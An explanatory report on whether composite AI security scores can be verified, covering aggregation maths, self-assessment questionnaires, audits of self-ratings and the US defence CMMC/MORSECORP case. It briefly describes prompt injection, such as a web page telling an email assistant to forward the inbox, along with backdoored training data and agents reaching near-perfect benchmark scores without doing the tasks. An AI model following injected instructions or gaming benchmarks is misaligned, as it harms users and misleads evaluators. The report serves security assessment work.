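# Composite security scores for AI systems: can they be verified, and how do they compare with established assurance?

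## What a composite security score is and what it means to verify one

A composite security score combines several narrower scores, called component scores, into one number or grade for how secure a system is. For AI systems, the component scores cover such things as how well a chatbot resists malicious instructions and how far its owner can trust its underlying software. Security companies, industry bodies and researchers all publish composite scores. Lakera's *AI Model Risk Index* gives each language model a risk score from 0 to 100. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, turns ratings on six dimensions into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. SandboxAQ's *Public AI Security Index* (2026) ranks popular models and also rates MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools and data.

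Composite scores appeal to security teams that have to approve many models, because they will seldom read a full test report on each. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes composite indexes and argues that interpreting one is easier than finding a common trend across many separate indicators. It also concedes that users often misread these indexes because they cannot see how the makers calculated them.

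Specialists also have not agreed on what a security score for AI should measure. Standards-setters and practitioners met near Washington in April 2026 to discuss how to secure AI, and *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026) listed what it means to measure an AI system's security among the basic questions still open. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that standards have to settle which components need securing, what threats they face, and what counts as adequate protection for each. Anyone who publishes a composite score has already answered these three questions, if only by choosing the components, the tests and the top of the scale.

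### An invented index with four components

Suppose an index rates any AI system from 0 to 100 on each of four components: prompt integrity, supply-chain health, access control and monitoring. It then publishes the average of the four ratings, weighted equally.

Prompt integrity is how well the system keeps to its legitimate instructions when someone tries to override them. The typical attack is prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the system reads, such as a line on a web page telling an email assistant to forward the whole inbox. A tester could try 1,000 injections and record the attack success rate, the share that succeed. If 50 succeed, the system scores 95. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes another approach for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. The tester scores the system in ordinary use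 and again under attack, by the same criteria, and compares the two scores. *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (2025) gives a third method, in which the tester runs each task with and without an injection and converts both outputs into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The score is the average cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way.

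Two methods that could both be labelled "prompt integrity" can rank the same assistants in opposite orders. One method measures how closely an assistant's output under a prompt injection resembles its normal output, and the other counts successful attacks. An assistant that stops with a warning has defeated the injection, but its similarity falls because the warning replaces its normal output. An assistant that finishes the task but also follows an injected instruction to forward the inbox may keep a high similarity. Counting successful attacks would rank the first assistant higher.

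Supply-chain health is how far anyone can trace and trust the models, data, software and tools used to build the system. A scorer might measure the share of these parts that have a known origin and a valid digital signature. Access control covers who may use the system, and what each user, or the AI acting for that user, may do. Scorers tend to rate it on a scale of levels. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) uses a scale that runs from 0, for no control, through basic login checks and role-based permissions, to 3, for multi-factor authentication and only the permissions each job needs. Monitoring is whether the operators would notice an attack in progress and could respond. The same framework rates abuse detection on a scale from none, through a simple threshold alarm and then linked signals, to automatic isolation.

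The components correspond to different routes of attack. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) puts poisoned data and supply-chain tampering in one group, and runtime attacks such as prompt injection and tool misuse in another. A model may resist every injection in the test and still have a back door planted in its training data.

### What averaging does to a weak component

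Suppose System A scores 95 on each of prompt integrity, access control and monitoring, but 15 on supply-chain health, while System B scores 75 on all four.

| Way of combining the four scores | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 75 | 75 |
| Geometric mean | about 60 | 75 |
| Harmonic mean | about 41 | 75 |
| Minimum | 15 | 75 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, (95 + 95 + 95 + 15) ÷ 4 = 75. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. The harmonic mean is 4 divided by the sum of 1/95, 1/95, 1/95 and 1/15. The minimum is the lowest score, 15.

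Under the arithmetic mean the two systems tie, and a third that scored 100 on three components and zero on the last would tie with them. This is called compensation, because high scores on some components offset low scores on others. System A scores 60 points lower than System B on supply-chain health but 20 points higher on each of the other three components. Unequal weights change how large a gain is needed to offset a loss, but they don't prevent the offsetting. A two-point gain on a component with weight 0.2 still cancels a one-point loss on a component with weight 0.4.

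The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for ranking countries, illustrates the problem with one country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 and another that scores 6 on everything. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The handbook adds that a geometric mean gives countries more incentive to improve their lowest scores, and the same applies to System A. Five more points on supply-chain health would raise its geometric mean by about 4.5, while five more on prompt integrity would raise it by less than 1. Either change would raise the arithmetic mean by 1.25, so an owner who wants a higher arithmetic mean will improve whichever component is cheapest to fix.

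This matters more for security than for league tables of countries, because attackers choose where to strike. Someone who wants the customer records in System A has little reason to spend weeks on injections that fail 95 times in 100 when it is easier to publish a tampered software package and wait for the system's builders to install it unchecked. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems built from many components, states more generally that a critical flaw in one component can jeopardise the security of the whole. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications*, Yarotskyi, D'Abruzzo Pereira and Campos (2026) rejected the ordinary weighted average for this reason when they scored the code of web applications, and used a weighted harmonic mean instead.

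Taking the minimum suits components that cover alternative ways in, such as a tampered package or an injected prompt, but it is too strict for some others. If System A's 15 were for monitoring, an attacker would still have to get past something else first, and the weak monitoring would affect how long the break-in lasted. Where an attacker has to defeat two safeguards in succession, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The method that Yarotskyi and colleagues build on has operators for both situations, "simultaneity", where criteria must hold together, and "replaceability", where one strength can stand in for another. An index maker who takes a plain average treats every component as replaceable, perhaps without realizing it. The OECD handbook formally states the assumption behind this, which is that a sum is legitimate only if the trade-off between any two components does not depend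 on the level of the others.

The weights involve judgement too. The handbook calls them value judgements whichever method produces them, and equal weights are no exception. It also warns that a weight in an average sets how much of one component makes up for a loss in another, and that most readers mistake it for a measure of importance.

*SkillTester* (2026), a published example, rates the security of agent skills, which are add-on packages that give an AI agent new abilities. It calculates the percentage of checks that a skill passes in each of three groups (abnormal behaviour, permission boundaries and sensitive data), then takes the unweighted average. A skill that averages 100 is labelled "Pass", one that averages at least 80 but less than 100 is labelled "Caution", and anything lower is "Risky". A skill must pass every check to get a "Pass", but high scores in some groups can offset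 a low score in another to earn a "Caution". For example, a skill that passes every check in the first two groups but only 40 per cent of the sensitive-data checks averages 80, and gets the same label as a skill that scores 99 in all three. The checks are also not weighted by severity, so *SkillTester* describes the score as a summary of how consistently a skill satisfies its checks.

Averaging also assumes that the numbers lie on an interval scale, where equal gaps stand for equal differences, as with degrees Celsius. On an ordinal scale, numbers show only order, like finishing places in a race. The access-control ladder is ordinal, because nobody has shown that the step from no control to a basic login is worth as much as the step from role permissions to the top level. Suppose one system is at level 3 for access control and 0 for monitoring, and another is at level 1 for both. Their averages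 are 1.5 and 1, so the first system ranks higher. If the four levels are relabelled 0, 4, 5 and 6, in the same order, the averages become 3 and 4, and the second system ranks higher. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), written for the US standards agency NIST, therefore does not count such levels as measurements. In its account, "level 3" stands for a set of qualities and has no numerical value outside its ladder. CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* goes further and keeps numbers out of decisions about software flaws altogether. The objection does not apply to an attack success rate, which is a proportion with a true zero, unless someone averages it with a converted level from a ladder.

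### Verification, validity and repeatability

Verification means checking that a score follows from its stated rule and from true inputs. For System A, checking the arithmetic takes a minute with a calculator, but checking the inputs takes much more work. The checker might look for signatures on a sample of the software parts, rerun some of the 1,000 injections, and inspect the permissions on the live system as well as the policy document that describes them. If the arithmetic and inputs are correct, the checker has confirmed the 75, and the same procedure would confirm System B's 75. Neither result shows whether averaging was a sensible way to combine the components.

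A score is valid if it measures what it is named for, which here is security against real attackers. Establishing validity requires comparing scores with what happens when people attack the systems. Such evidence is rare even for ordinary software. *A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (2021) reports, citing earlier reviews, that hardly any security metric has solid theory or evidence for the correlation its makers assert. This is partly because metrics tend to rely on what is easy to count. Schroeder and colleagues distinguish implementation measures, such as the percentage of systems with up-to-date patches, from effectiveness measures, which concern whether the controls achieve their purpose. A score based only on implementation measures can be accurate but give a buyer little information about effectiveness.

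*No Security Meter for AI* (2026), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a research group on machine learning security, argues that no benchmark can measure an AI system's security. It cites work at the University of California, Berkeley, showing that AI agents could get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks without completing a single task. A verifier who recalculated one of those scores would have found the arithmetic correct. The Berkeley benchmarks test capability, but BIML extends the result to security, arguing that security emerges from a whole system and is harder to measure than any single skill. This is a good reason to doubt a score without evidence of validity, but a well-designed attack test may still have some predictive value, at least for attacks like those in the test.

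Goldman quotes Apostol Vassilev, who supervises AI security research at NIST, as saying that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. A prompt-integrity score of 95 therefore describes how well the tested version of the system resisted the attacks the tester tried. New attacks can make the score out of date even if the system doesn't change.

A score is repeatable if another competent assessor, given the same system, would reach the same score. Schroeder and colleagues ask for results that do not depend on who takes the measurement. A public formula does not guarantee this. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score from 0 to 10 for software flaws, has a fixed formula, but people supply the inputs by judgement. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) asked 59 users to rate vulnerabilities from its main study again,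 and 68 per cent of them gave different severity ratings the second time. Assessors who disagree with their own earlier ratings are unlikely to agree reliably with each other.

A small disagreement about a score can change the rating when the score is near a threshold. CERT/CC notes that the designers of CVSS aimed for accuracy within half a point, and calculates that a flaw scored 8.9 is therefore about 60 per cent "high" and 40 per cent "critical", since the dividing line is 9.0. Results from tests of AI systems also vary by chance, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed and the attempts are independent, the resulting score of 95 has a margin of roughly 1.4 points either way from sampling error alone. With 100 attempts the margin is about 4 points, so reporting the score to one decimal place is false precision.

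### Who does the checking, and how much assurance it gives

In a self-assessment, the organisation that owns or sells the system does the scoring. It knows the system best and has the most to gain from a high score. SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?*, a 15-item questionnaire from a security training organisation, tries to limit inflated scores by telling respondents to give themselves no more than stage 2 of five for any capability they cannot support with a document, policy or metric. But respondents apply the cap themselves, and nobody else has to see the evidence. As a modest internal safeguard, Schroeder and colleagues suggest having someone other than the owner of the information collect it.

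In a customer assessment, the buyer is in charge and wants to find the faults, but how much it may inspect depends on its bargaining power, and the findings usually stay between the two companies. A third-party assessment comes from a body independent of both the system's owner and its customers. SandboxAQ describes its benchmarks as independent and verifiable, but its own product, AQtive Guard, powers them. A firm with no stake in any of the models it ranks may still benefit when readers conclude that they need a security product.

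Auditors use "assurance" to mean a justified statement, made by an independent examiner against stated criteria, that other people can rely on. The criteria are the benchmarks the examiner uses to judge a claim. An examiner can begin to assess the claim "This system scored 75 on 1 June under version 2 of the index" if version 2 defines every input, but cannot assess "This system is secure" because it names no criteria.

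Auditors offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the examiner gathers enough evidence to state with high but not absolute confidence that, for example, the score complies with the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, the examiner does less work, often mainly asking questions and looking for figures that seem out of line, and concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the score is wrong. A reader who sees only the word "assured" on a vendor's website cannot tell which level the examiner gave. "Material" also needs a definition, since an error of two points is trivial for most purposes but decisive if a customer refuses every system below 75. Even reasonable assurance covers only whether the score meets the criteria. If the criteria require an arithmetic mean and the vendor publishes nothing else, an examiner can give a clean opinion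 on System A without the buyer learning that one of its component scores is 15.

### Five questions to ask of any score

1. Is the rule public and fixed? An outsider needs the components, the weights, the way of combining them and the date of the version. If the maker can revise the rule quietly, a rise from 70 to 75 may come from the revision.

2. Can an outsider inspect the inputs? A published formula is of little use to a checker who cannot see the test results, configuration records or questionnaire answers that went into it.

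3. Would another assessor get the same number? The best evidence is a trial in which several people score the same system separately. Precise instructions help, but they are no substitute for the trial.

4. Does a higher number go with fewer successful attacks? Incident records could show this, and so could attacks by testers who had no part in designing the score.

5. Who produced the score, who paid for it, and what follows if it is wrong? A false figure in a marketing brochure may cost a company some embarrassment. The same figure in a government contract can expose it to legal action, which gives it a reason to check the number before anyone else does.

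## AI security questionnaires that organisations score themselves

An organisation can score its own AI security by rating each safeguard on a scale and putting the ratings into a formula. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, from a team at the University of Southampton, describes an unusually rigorous way to do this. An assessor rates each safeguard against a written description, software calculates the result, and the team has proved mathematically that the software follows its rules. The assessor could be an outsider, but much of the evidence is in internal records that only the system's owner can see.

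### How the ratings become a result

The framework lists 62 safeguards, called controls, and the assessor rates each from 0 to 3. Model provenance, the record of where a model came from, scores 0 if it is untracked, 1 if stated, 2 if documented and 3 if cryptographically signed. Filtering against prompt injection scores 0 if there is no filter, 1 for manual rules, 2 for a limited hybrid and 3 for continuous and verified filtering.

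The software then estimates how well the controls block the techniques in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE. ATLAS links each technique to mitigations, or general defences, but it doesn't explain how to tell whether an organisation has them. The Southampton team therefore wrote its own mapping from mitigations to controls. The calculation has three steps:

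1. Each mitigation gets a strength from 0 to 3. Some of its controls are mandatory, while others are compensating, meaning that any one of them will do. The strength is the lowest mandatory rating or the highest compensating rating, whichever is lower.
2. Each technique gets a feasibility level from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. The level is 3 if any core mitigation has a strength of 0. Failing that, it is 2 if any core mitigation is at 1 or any optional one is at 0, and 1 if any core mitigation is at 2 or any optional one is at 1. It is 0 only if every core mitigation is at 3 and every optional one is at 2 or more.
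3. The software multiplies each feasibility level by a rating from 0 to 3 for the harm the attack would do, and adds up the products. A high total is bad.

Taking the lowest mandatory rating stops a strong control from hiding a weak one, as happened in System A's average. The final sum can still hide a decline against one technique if the system improves against another. The paper calls the total a heuristic because the levels show only order, and it gives more weight to the number of techniques at each level. It does not forecast how often attacks will happen or claim compliance with any certification scheme.

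### What the team proved

The team used an SMT solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of logical conditions, to look for ratings that would violate each property they wanted to prove. Each rating has only four possible values, so the solver could rule out counterexamples across all combinations. It found no counterexamples in 302 searches covering 32 mitigations and 54 techniques.

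| Property | What it guarantees | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | Every strength and feasibility level stays between 0 and 3 | 86 |
| Totality | Any set of ratings gives every technique a feasibility level | 54 |
| Ordered semantic consistency | The software returns the highest feasibility level whose conditions the ratings meet | 108 |
| Monotonicity | Raising a rating never makes an attack more feasible | 54 |

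These guarantees are useful because ordinary testing could easily miss a bug that penalised a company for improving one control in some rare combination. But all four properties concern only how the result is calculated from the ratings. They would still hold if the ratings were false, or if the mapping were poor and, for example, treated a data-retention policy as the main defence against prompt injection.

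### One false rating

Suppose an attacker wants a company to deploy a tampered model. The paper does not print its full mapping, so this example uses an invented one. The invented mapping has one core mitigation with two mandatory controls, model provenance and version pinning (fixing the exact version of each software part). It also has one optional mitigation, which depends on incident response. The company scores 3 for pinning and verifying its versions and 2 for having staff trained to handle incidents. It should score 0 for provenance because it doesn't track where its models come from, but its assessor enters 3.

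| | True rating | False rating |
|---|---|---|
| Model provenance | 0 | 3 |
| Version pinning | 3 | 3 |
| Strength of core mitigation | 0 | 3 |
| Strength of optional mitigation | 2 | 2 |
| Feasibility of the attack | 3 | 0 |
| Added to the total, if harm is rated 2 | 6 | 0 |

The false rating moves the attack from the worst level to the best. Every number is still in range, the software returns the correct level for the ratings it received, and anyone who reruns it will get the same answer. The score is also monotonic, meaning a higher rating never makes the result worse, so the company can't lose by exaggerating. Any sensible security score has this property, so a scorer has to check the inputs to catch exaggeration.

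*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* makes such checks easier. In its trial, the team listed which files counted as evidence for each control and scored the control 0 if those files were missing or did not show it. Each result also includes a trace to its evidence, so a sceptic with access can check it. This works well for a file of checksums, which anyone can recompute, but less well for access control, where the permitted evidence is the project's README, security policy and documentation. An owner could support a false rating by writing a false sentence in the README. Cryptographic proof that a test was run as stated could partly solve this problem, but only for controls that a test can measure.

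### The trial on five projects

The team rated five open-source AI projects on the 15 controls it could judge from public files. None of the 15 comes from the framework's group of controls for language models, so filters against prompt injection did not count, even for vLLM, software that runs language models. Harm was fixed at 2 for every technique, so the worst possible total was 54 × 3 × 2 = 324.

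| Project | Total from actual ratings | Total with up to eight ratings set to 3 | Techniques at the worst level, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19, 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25, 25 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30, 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42, 38 |
| Cassava Example | 324 | 266 | 54, 43 |

The team got the second set of totals by entering top ratings for the same group of controls in each project and rerunning the calculation, without changing any software. They wanted to see whether the total would respond to stronger security. Entering those ratings falsely would also have lowered the totals by 7 to 18 per cent, but every project would still have had many techniques at the worst level.

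The team then made real improvements to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding automatic code scanning and an automatically generated list of software components. In each project, one technique improved by one level, which lowered the total by 2 points. The typed-in ratings had lowered the totals by 14 and 22 points, although they covered more controls.

A second assessor rated two of the projects from the same files. The two assessors gave the same rating in 18 of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 29. The exception was vulnerability scanning in KServe, which one rated 0 and the other 2. The paper infers that such small differences are unlikely to change the results much. That may be too optimistic, because a 0 on a mandatory control of a core mitigation is enough to put an attack at the worst level, and in seven of the 12 disagreements only one assessor gave a 0.

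The choice of mapping affected some projects' scores more than others. When the team treated every control as mandatory, all five projects scored 324 before and after the typed-in improvements. When any one control could substitute for the others, KServe scored 192 instead of 198. The ratings were identical each time, so a buyer who sees KServe's total needs to know which mapping produced it.

### Two simpler questionnaires

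The SANS Institute questionnaire takes about ten minutes and places an organisation at one of five stages, from "Unaware" to "Optimizing". Its 15 questions fall into three equal groups: Protect, on securing AI systems; Utilize, on using AI for security work; and Govern, on policy and oversight. The respondent picks an industry profile, which sets the weights.

This mixture makes the result hard to read as a measure of how secure an organisation's AI is. A security team can raise the overall stage by using AI better to sort its alerts, without making any AI system harder to attack. The score for prompt injection and similar attacks depends on how rigorously the organisation tests its systems, not on how many of the attacks succeed. A dedicated testing team with automated tests earns a 4.

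SANS limits how far a high score in one group can offset a low score in another. The overall stage can't be more than one above the lowest group, or more than one above Govern. (The limit on the lowest group already implies the one on Govern, apart from rounding.) Suppose an organisation scores 5, 5 and 2, with Govern lowest and equal weights. Its average is 4, but the cap limits it to stage 3. If it is slightly generous and rates Govern 3, the cap rises and it reaches stage 4. The cap makes an honest result more informative, but it also gives organisations more to gain from overrating their weakest group.

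Requiring documents above stage 2 is a partial defence, though a policy that nobody follows would satisfy it. SANS promises respondents a stage, a scoring breakdown and guidance on priorities. It also sells training, and invites respondents to talk to an adviser who can plan training to close the gaps. SANS can therefore benefit from a low score, even though the respondent may prefer a high one.

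Google claims much less for its *Risk Self Assessment*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), and suggests using it to "start conversations and guide further research". The tool has 13 questions and sorts 15 risks into those relevant to the organisation and those the organisation has mitigated, without giving a score. Google says the results are for information only, do not replace professional advice and carry no liability for Google. It also says it does not collect the answers, so it could not confirm them if a customer asked.

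Even this modest format can mislead. For prompt injection, the report uses two answers: whether the organisation does adversarial testing and training, and whether it builds or deploys AI agents that can act for users. Those answers can help a team decide what to look at next, but they are weak evidence for listing prompt injection under "Risks which you have mitigated", because a team can test for an attack and still be vulnerable to it.

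### Self-ratings against independent ratings

The best argument for self-assessment is that it needs few resources. *Assessing and Improving Cybersecurity Maturity for SMEs* (2020) says that small firms need assessments they can do themselves with minimal extra resources, and that existing models are too complex for this. Large organisations have limited resources too. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Bella Powell, the UK government's cyber director, told MPs that the staff who gather evidence for reviewers are often the same people who patch the systems. UK Government Security's *Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026), a sample review of one system at a fictional ministry, is 55 pages long. A ten-minute questionnaire can at least show a company that it has no list of its AI models, and the company can start making one the same day.

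Governments that have checked self-ratings of ordinary IT security have found them too high. Until 2023, UK departments assessed themselves against minimum standards, and nobody validated the answers. Under a new scheme, GovAssure, 35 organisations assessed 72 critical systems, and independent reviewers then examined 58 of them. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported in *Government cyber resilience* (2025) that departments had "largely overestimated" their resilience. Both sets of ratings used the same framework, so a change of standard cannot explain the gap. Neither the National Audit Office nor Powell quantified the gap.

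Powell told the Public Accounts Committee that organisations with higher independent scores also rated themselves more accurately, so the gap was wider among those with weaker security. This is a serious problem for anyone comparing vendors by their self-assessed scores. When the weakest vendors overrate themselves most, their scores move closer to those of the strongest, and a buyer can't correct for this by subtracting the same number of points from every score.

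Australian auditors have found similar errors. In New South Wales, all nine lead agencies in one audit had overstated their maturity on at least one of 20 mandatory requirements, according to iTnews' *NSW gov cyber security progress "insufficient", audit finds*. They did so even though the policy set no minimum level. Seven of the nine could not produce evidence for their ratings on eight basic controls, though missing evidence does not prove that a rating is false. The Australian National Audit Office checked three federal bodies that had each reported one security measure as fully implemented, and two were wrong. But in a later federal audit, reported in HR Career's *Cyber immaturity revealed*, the two bodies out of 19 that claimed the "managing" level could both support it with evidence.

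Many self-assessments are still not independently checked, even where auditors have repeatedly found errors. The Audit Office of NSW's *Cyber security insights 2025* (2025) found that 59 per cent of reporting agencies had no independent assurance over their returns. It also found that 66 returns covered 177 agencies, so a combined return could hide an agency with unusually weak controls.

These audits covered conventional IT in public bodies, and the size of the error may differ for AI companies. But AI companies have a stronger motive to exaggerate if they use the score to win customers, as US defence contractors did before outside inspections began. A company that exaggerates a private score mostly harms itself, because it overlooks its own gaps. If it advertises the score, customers bear part of the risk and usually can't see the evidence. The company could reasonably publish the completed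 questionnaire, labelled as its own answers, and provide the supporting documents on request, since customers can't check a bare "stage 4".

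## How US defence contractors' self-assessed score came under outside inspection

Since 2020, US defence contractors have had to score their own computer security with a fixed formula and file the total in a government database. Unlike most answers to the AI questionnaires, this score has legal consequences. A contractor without a score can miss out on a contract, and one that leaves a false score on file can face a fraud case. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, planned to make outside inspection compulsory for many of these companies from November 2026, but suspended the plan in July 2026.

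### How the score works

The score covers the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the US standards agency. The requirements apply to contractors that hold controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but must be protected by agencies under a law or government policy. Some are technical, such as encrypting data on mobile devices, and others are as simple as escorting visitors.

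Under the Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), a company starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it does not meet. The deduction is 5 points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of protected information, 3 if the effect would be specific and confined, and 1 if it would be limited or indirect.

| Points lost if unmet | Number of requirements | Most a company can lose |
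|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 220 |
| 3 | 14 | 42 |
| 1 | 51 | 51 |
| No value | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 110 | 313 |

A company that meets none of the requirements would therefore score 110 − 313 = −203. The requirement with no point value is to have a system security plan, a document that describes the system and how it meets the other requirements. A company without this plan cannot get a score, because the assessment starts from it.

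Suppose a company loses 3 points because it uses multi-factor authentication only for remote and privileged users, 5 because it doesn't control USB sticks and other removable media, and 1 because it reassigns old user names too soon. Its score is 110 − 9 = 101. With no multi-factor authentication at all, it would have lost 5 points for that requirement instead of 3. Only multi-factor authentication and encryption allow partial credit. For the other requirements, a half-finished safeguard generally counts as missing. Plans to close the gaps don't restore any points, but a company without such plans loses another 3, which would lower this one's score to 98.

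Like an average, this sum lets strengths offset a serious weakness. A company that meets every requirement except limiting access to authorised users scores 105, yet the department says this one failure makes the other 21 access-control requirements ineffective. If the company also lost the points for those 21, it would score 56.

The values are fixed, but assessors must still use judgement. They may count a requirement as met despite a temporary fault if the company has a proper plan to fix it. The department's only time limit is that the fix be made within a reasonable period, so two honest assessors could easily disagree. The current regulation, in eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, describes the score as a measurement of "implementation status", so it does not measure effectiveness.

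### Filing the number

Contractors enter the score in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), a database that defence buyers use to judge suppliers. They give the date, the total and the systems it covers, but not the points for each requirement. A buyer who sees a score of 105 can't tell whether the company has five minor gaps or has failed to control who logs in.

The Department of Defense attaches a confidence level to each score. A contractor's own score gets "Low" because the contractor produced it. For "Medium", trained government staff read the security plan and look for descriptions that do not properly address a requirement. For "High", they also examine evidence such as recent vulnerability scans, or have the company demonstrate its multi-factor authentication. All three levels use the same scoring formula. In both government reviews, the assessor is a customer with enough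 bargaining power to insist on seeing the evidence.

Under the contract rule in the Department of Defense's *Draft Interim Rule*, a company subject to the 110 requirements needed a score no more than three years old when it won a contract. The score did not have to be high, so a company could admit to gaps and still be eligible. But buyers could see the score, which gave every bidder a reason to report a high one.

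### The MORSECORP case

In January 2021, MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts, filed a score of 104. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP left the 104 in the database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It agreed to pay $4.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

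A company with a score of 104 has lost only 6 points. A score of −142 means losing 252, which takes at least 56 unmet requirements. The consultant's finding came 18 months after the filing, so it doesn't establish the exact score for January 2021. But MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the requirements at any time from January 2018 to February 2023, and that some of the gaps could have led to significant exploitation of its network. It also admitted using an outside email host for more than four years without ensuring the host met the required security standard. Until January 2021, the month it filed the score of 104, it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems.

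The legal basis was the False Claims Act, which makes companies liable for false claims for government money. The Justice Department alleged that MORSECORP's requests for payment were false because the company knew it was not meeting the security terms of its contracts. The government has to show that the company knew, so an inaccurate score alone does not create liability. The settlement resolved these allegations without a trial, and MORSECORP accepted responsibility for the facts.

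The Act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. MORSECORP's head of security brought this case, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, and received $851,000, or about 18 per cent. The prospect of a share gives employees who can see the evidence a strong reason to report a false score, which helps buyers who see only a total.

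Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its SPRS score promptly after receiving a lower third-party result. The consultant's report made it much harder for MORSECORP to argue that it had made an honest mistake. A company that avoided hiring a consultant for this reason could still be at risk if its own security staff knew about the gaps.

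### How common overstated scores are

The number of prosecutions is a poor guide to how many contractors overstate their scores. The MORSECORP settlement was the ninth under a cyber-fraud initiative that the Justice Department announced in 2021, and only the third to focus on NIST SP 800-171, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). A case usually needs an insider willing to come forward and proof of what the company knew, so many false scores could go undetected. Three cases among tens of thousands of contractors are also not evidence that most scores are false.

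No government audit appears to have published a count of US defence contractors' overstated scores like the one auditors in New South Wales published for state agencies. The strongest general claim against self-assessment comes from the Cyber AB, the non-profit that accredits assessors for the Pentagon's inspection programme. Its *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026) calls self-assessment "a failed methodology" and says the Pentagon has empirical evidence of this. The paper gives no figures, and the Cyber AB's own role depends on the inspections continuing.

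The Cyber AB's account of its own self-assessments is more persuasive, because it had no reason to make up something embarrassing about itself. It had to meet the same 110 requirements, and it says its self-assessments were less rigorous than a later practice assessment and the government's inspection. It attributes this to a conflict of interest that could arise in any company, because the IT staff who report the gaps to management are often the people management will blame for them. An overstated score can therefore come from ordinary self-protection as well as from fraud.

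Many contractors also doubted the accuracy of their self-assessed scores, which reached a record high in 2026, according to Poireault (2026) in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, describes a similar pattern in surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell security products or services to contractors, and opinion surveys cannot establish how accurate any score is.

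The Pentagon probably has better data. A "High" assessment starts with the contractor scoring itself and submitting the result, so the department should hold both a self-assessed score and an inspected score for the same companies. Publishing the typical difference would answer much of the question. That difference might still understate the problem, because a company that expects inspectors is likely to score itself more carefully than one that doesn't.

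### The inspection programme

The Department of Defense responded to unreliable scores with a regulation, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). It set up a programme meant to verify that contractors have the safeguards their contracts require. CMMC has three levels, which depend on the type and sensitivity of the information a contractor handles.

| Level | Requirements | Assessor under the original plan | During the suspension |
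|---|---|---|---|
| 1, for non-public contract information | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor, every year | No change |
| 2, for controlled unclassified information | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor or an accredited firm, depending on the contract | The contractor, every three years |
| 3, for more sensitive work | Level 2 plus a selection from NIST SP 800-172 | A government assessment centre | Contracts may not require it |

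Level 2 still uses the scoring rule that starts at 110. In some cases, a company with gaps can get a conditional status, but it must close them within 180 days. It must also affirm every year that it still complies, or its status lapses. These affirmations matter legally because they make it harder for a company to file a score once and then ignore it.

The Cyber AB authorises the firms that carry out Level 2 inspections and enforces a code of conduct. These firms must meet the 110 requirements themselves and pass an inspection by the government's assessment centre. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, runs the organisation that certifies individual assessors. By August 2026 there were more than 110 firms and 1,100 certified assessors, and about 2,000 contractors had received Level 2 certificates.

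A contractor chooses its own assessment firm and pays it under a private agreement. The firm has no stake in the contractor's sales, but it competes for customers who want to pass, which puts pressure on it to be lenient. Accreditation and the code of conduct are meant to limit that pressure. The government's own inspectors don't face it, but the Cyber AB argues that the department could never hire enough of them to replace the private firms.

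The programme began on November 10, 2025 with a first phase that relied mainly on self-assessment. A second phase, due to begin on November 10, 2026, would have required many contractors to hire an accredited firm to assess them. On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended that phase and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme (*Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). A companion memo instructed officials to remove the outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

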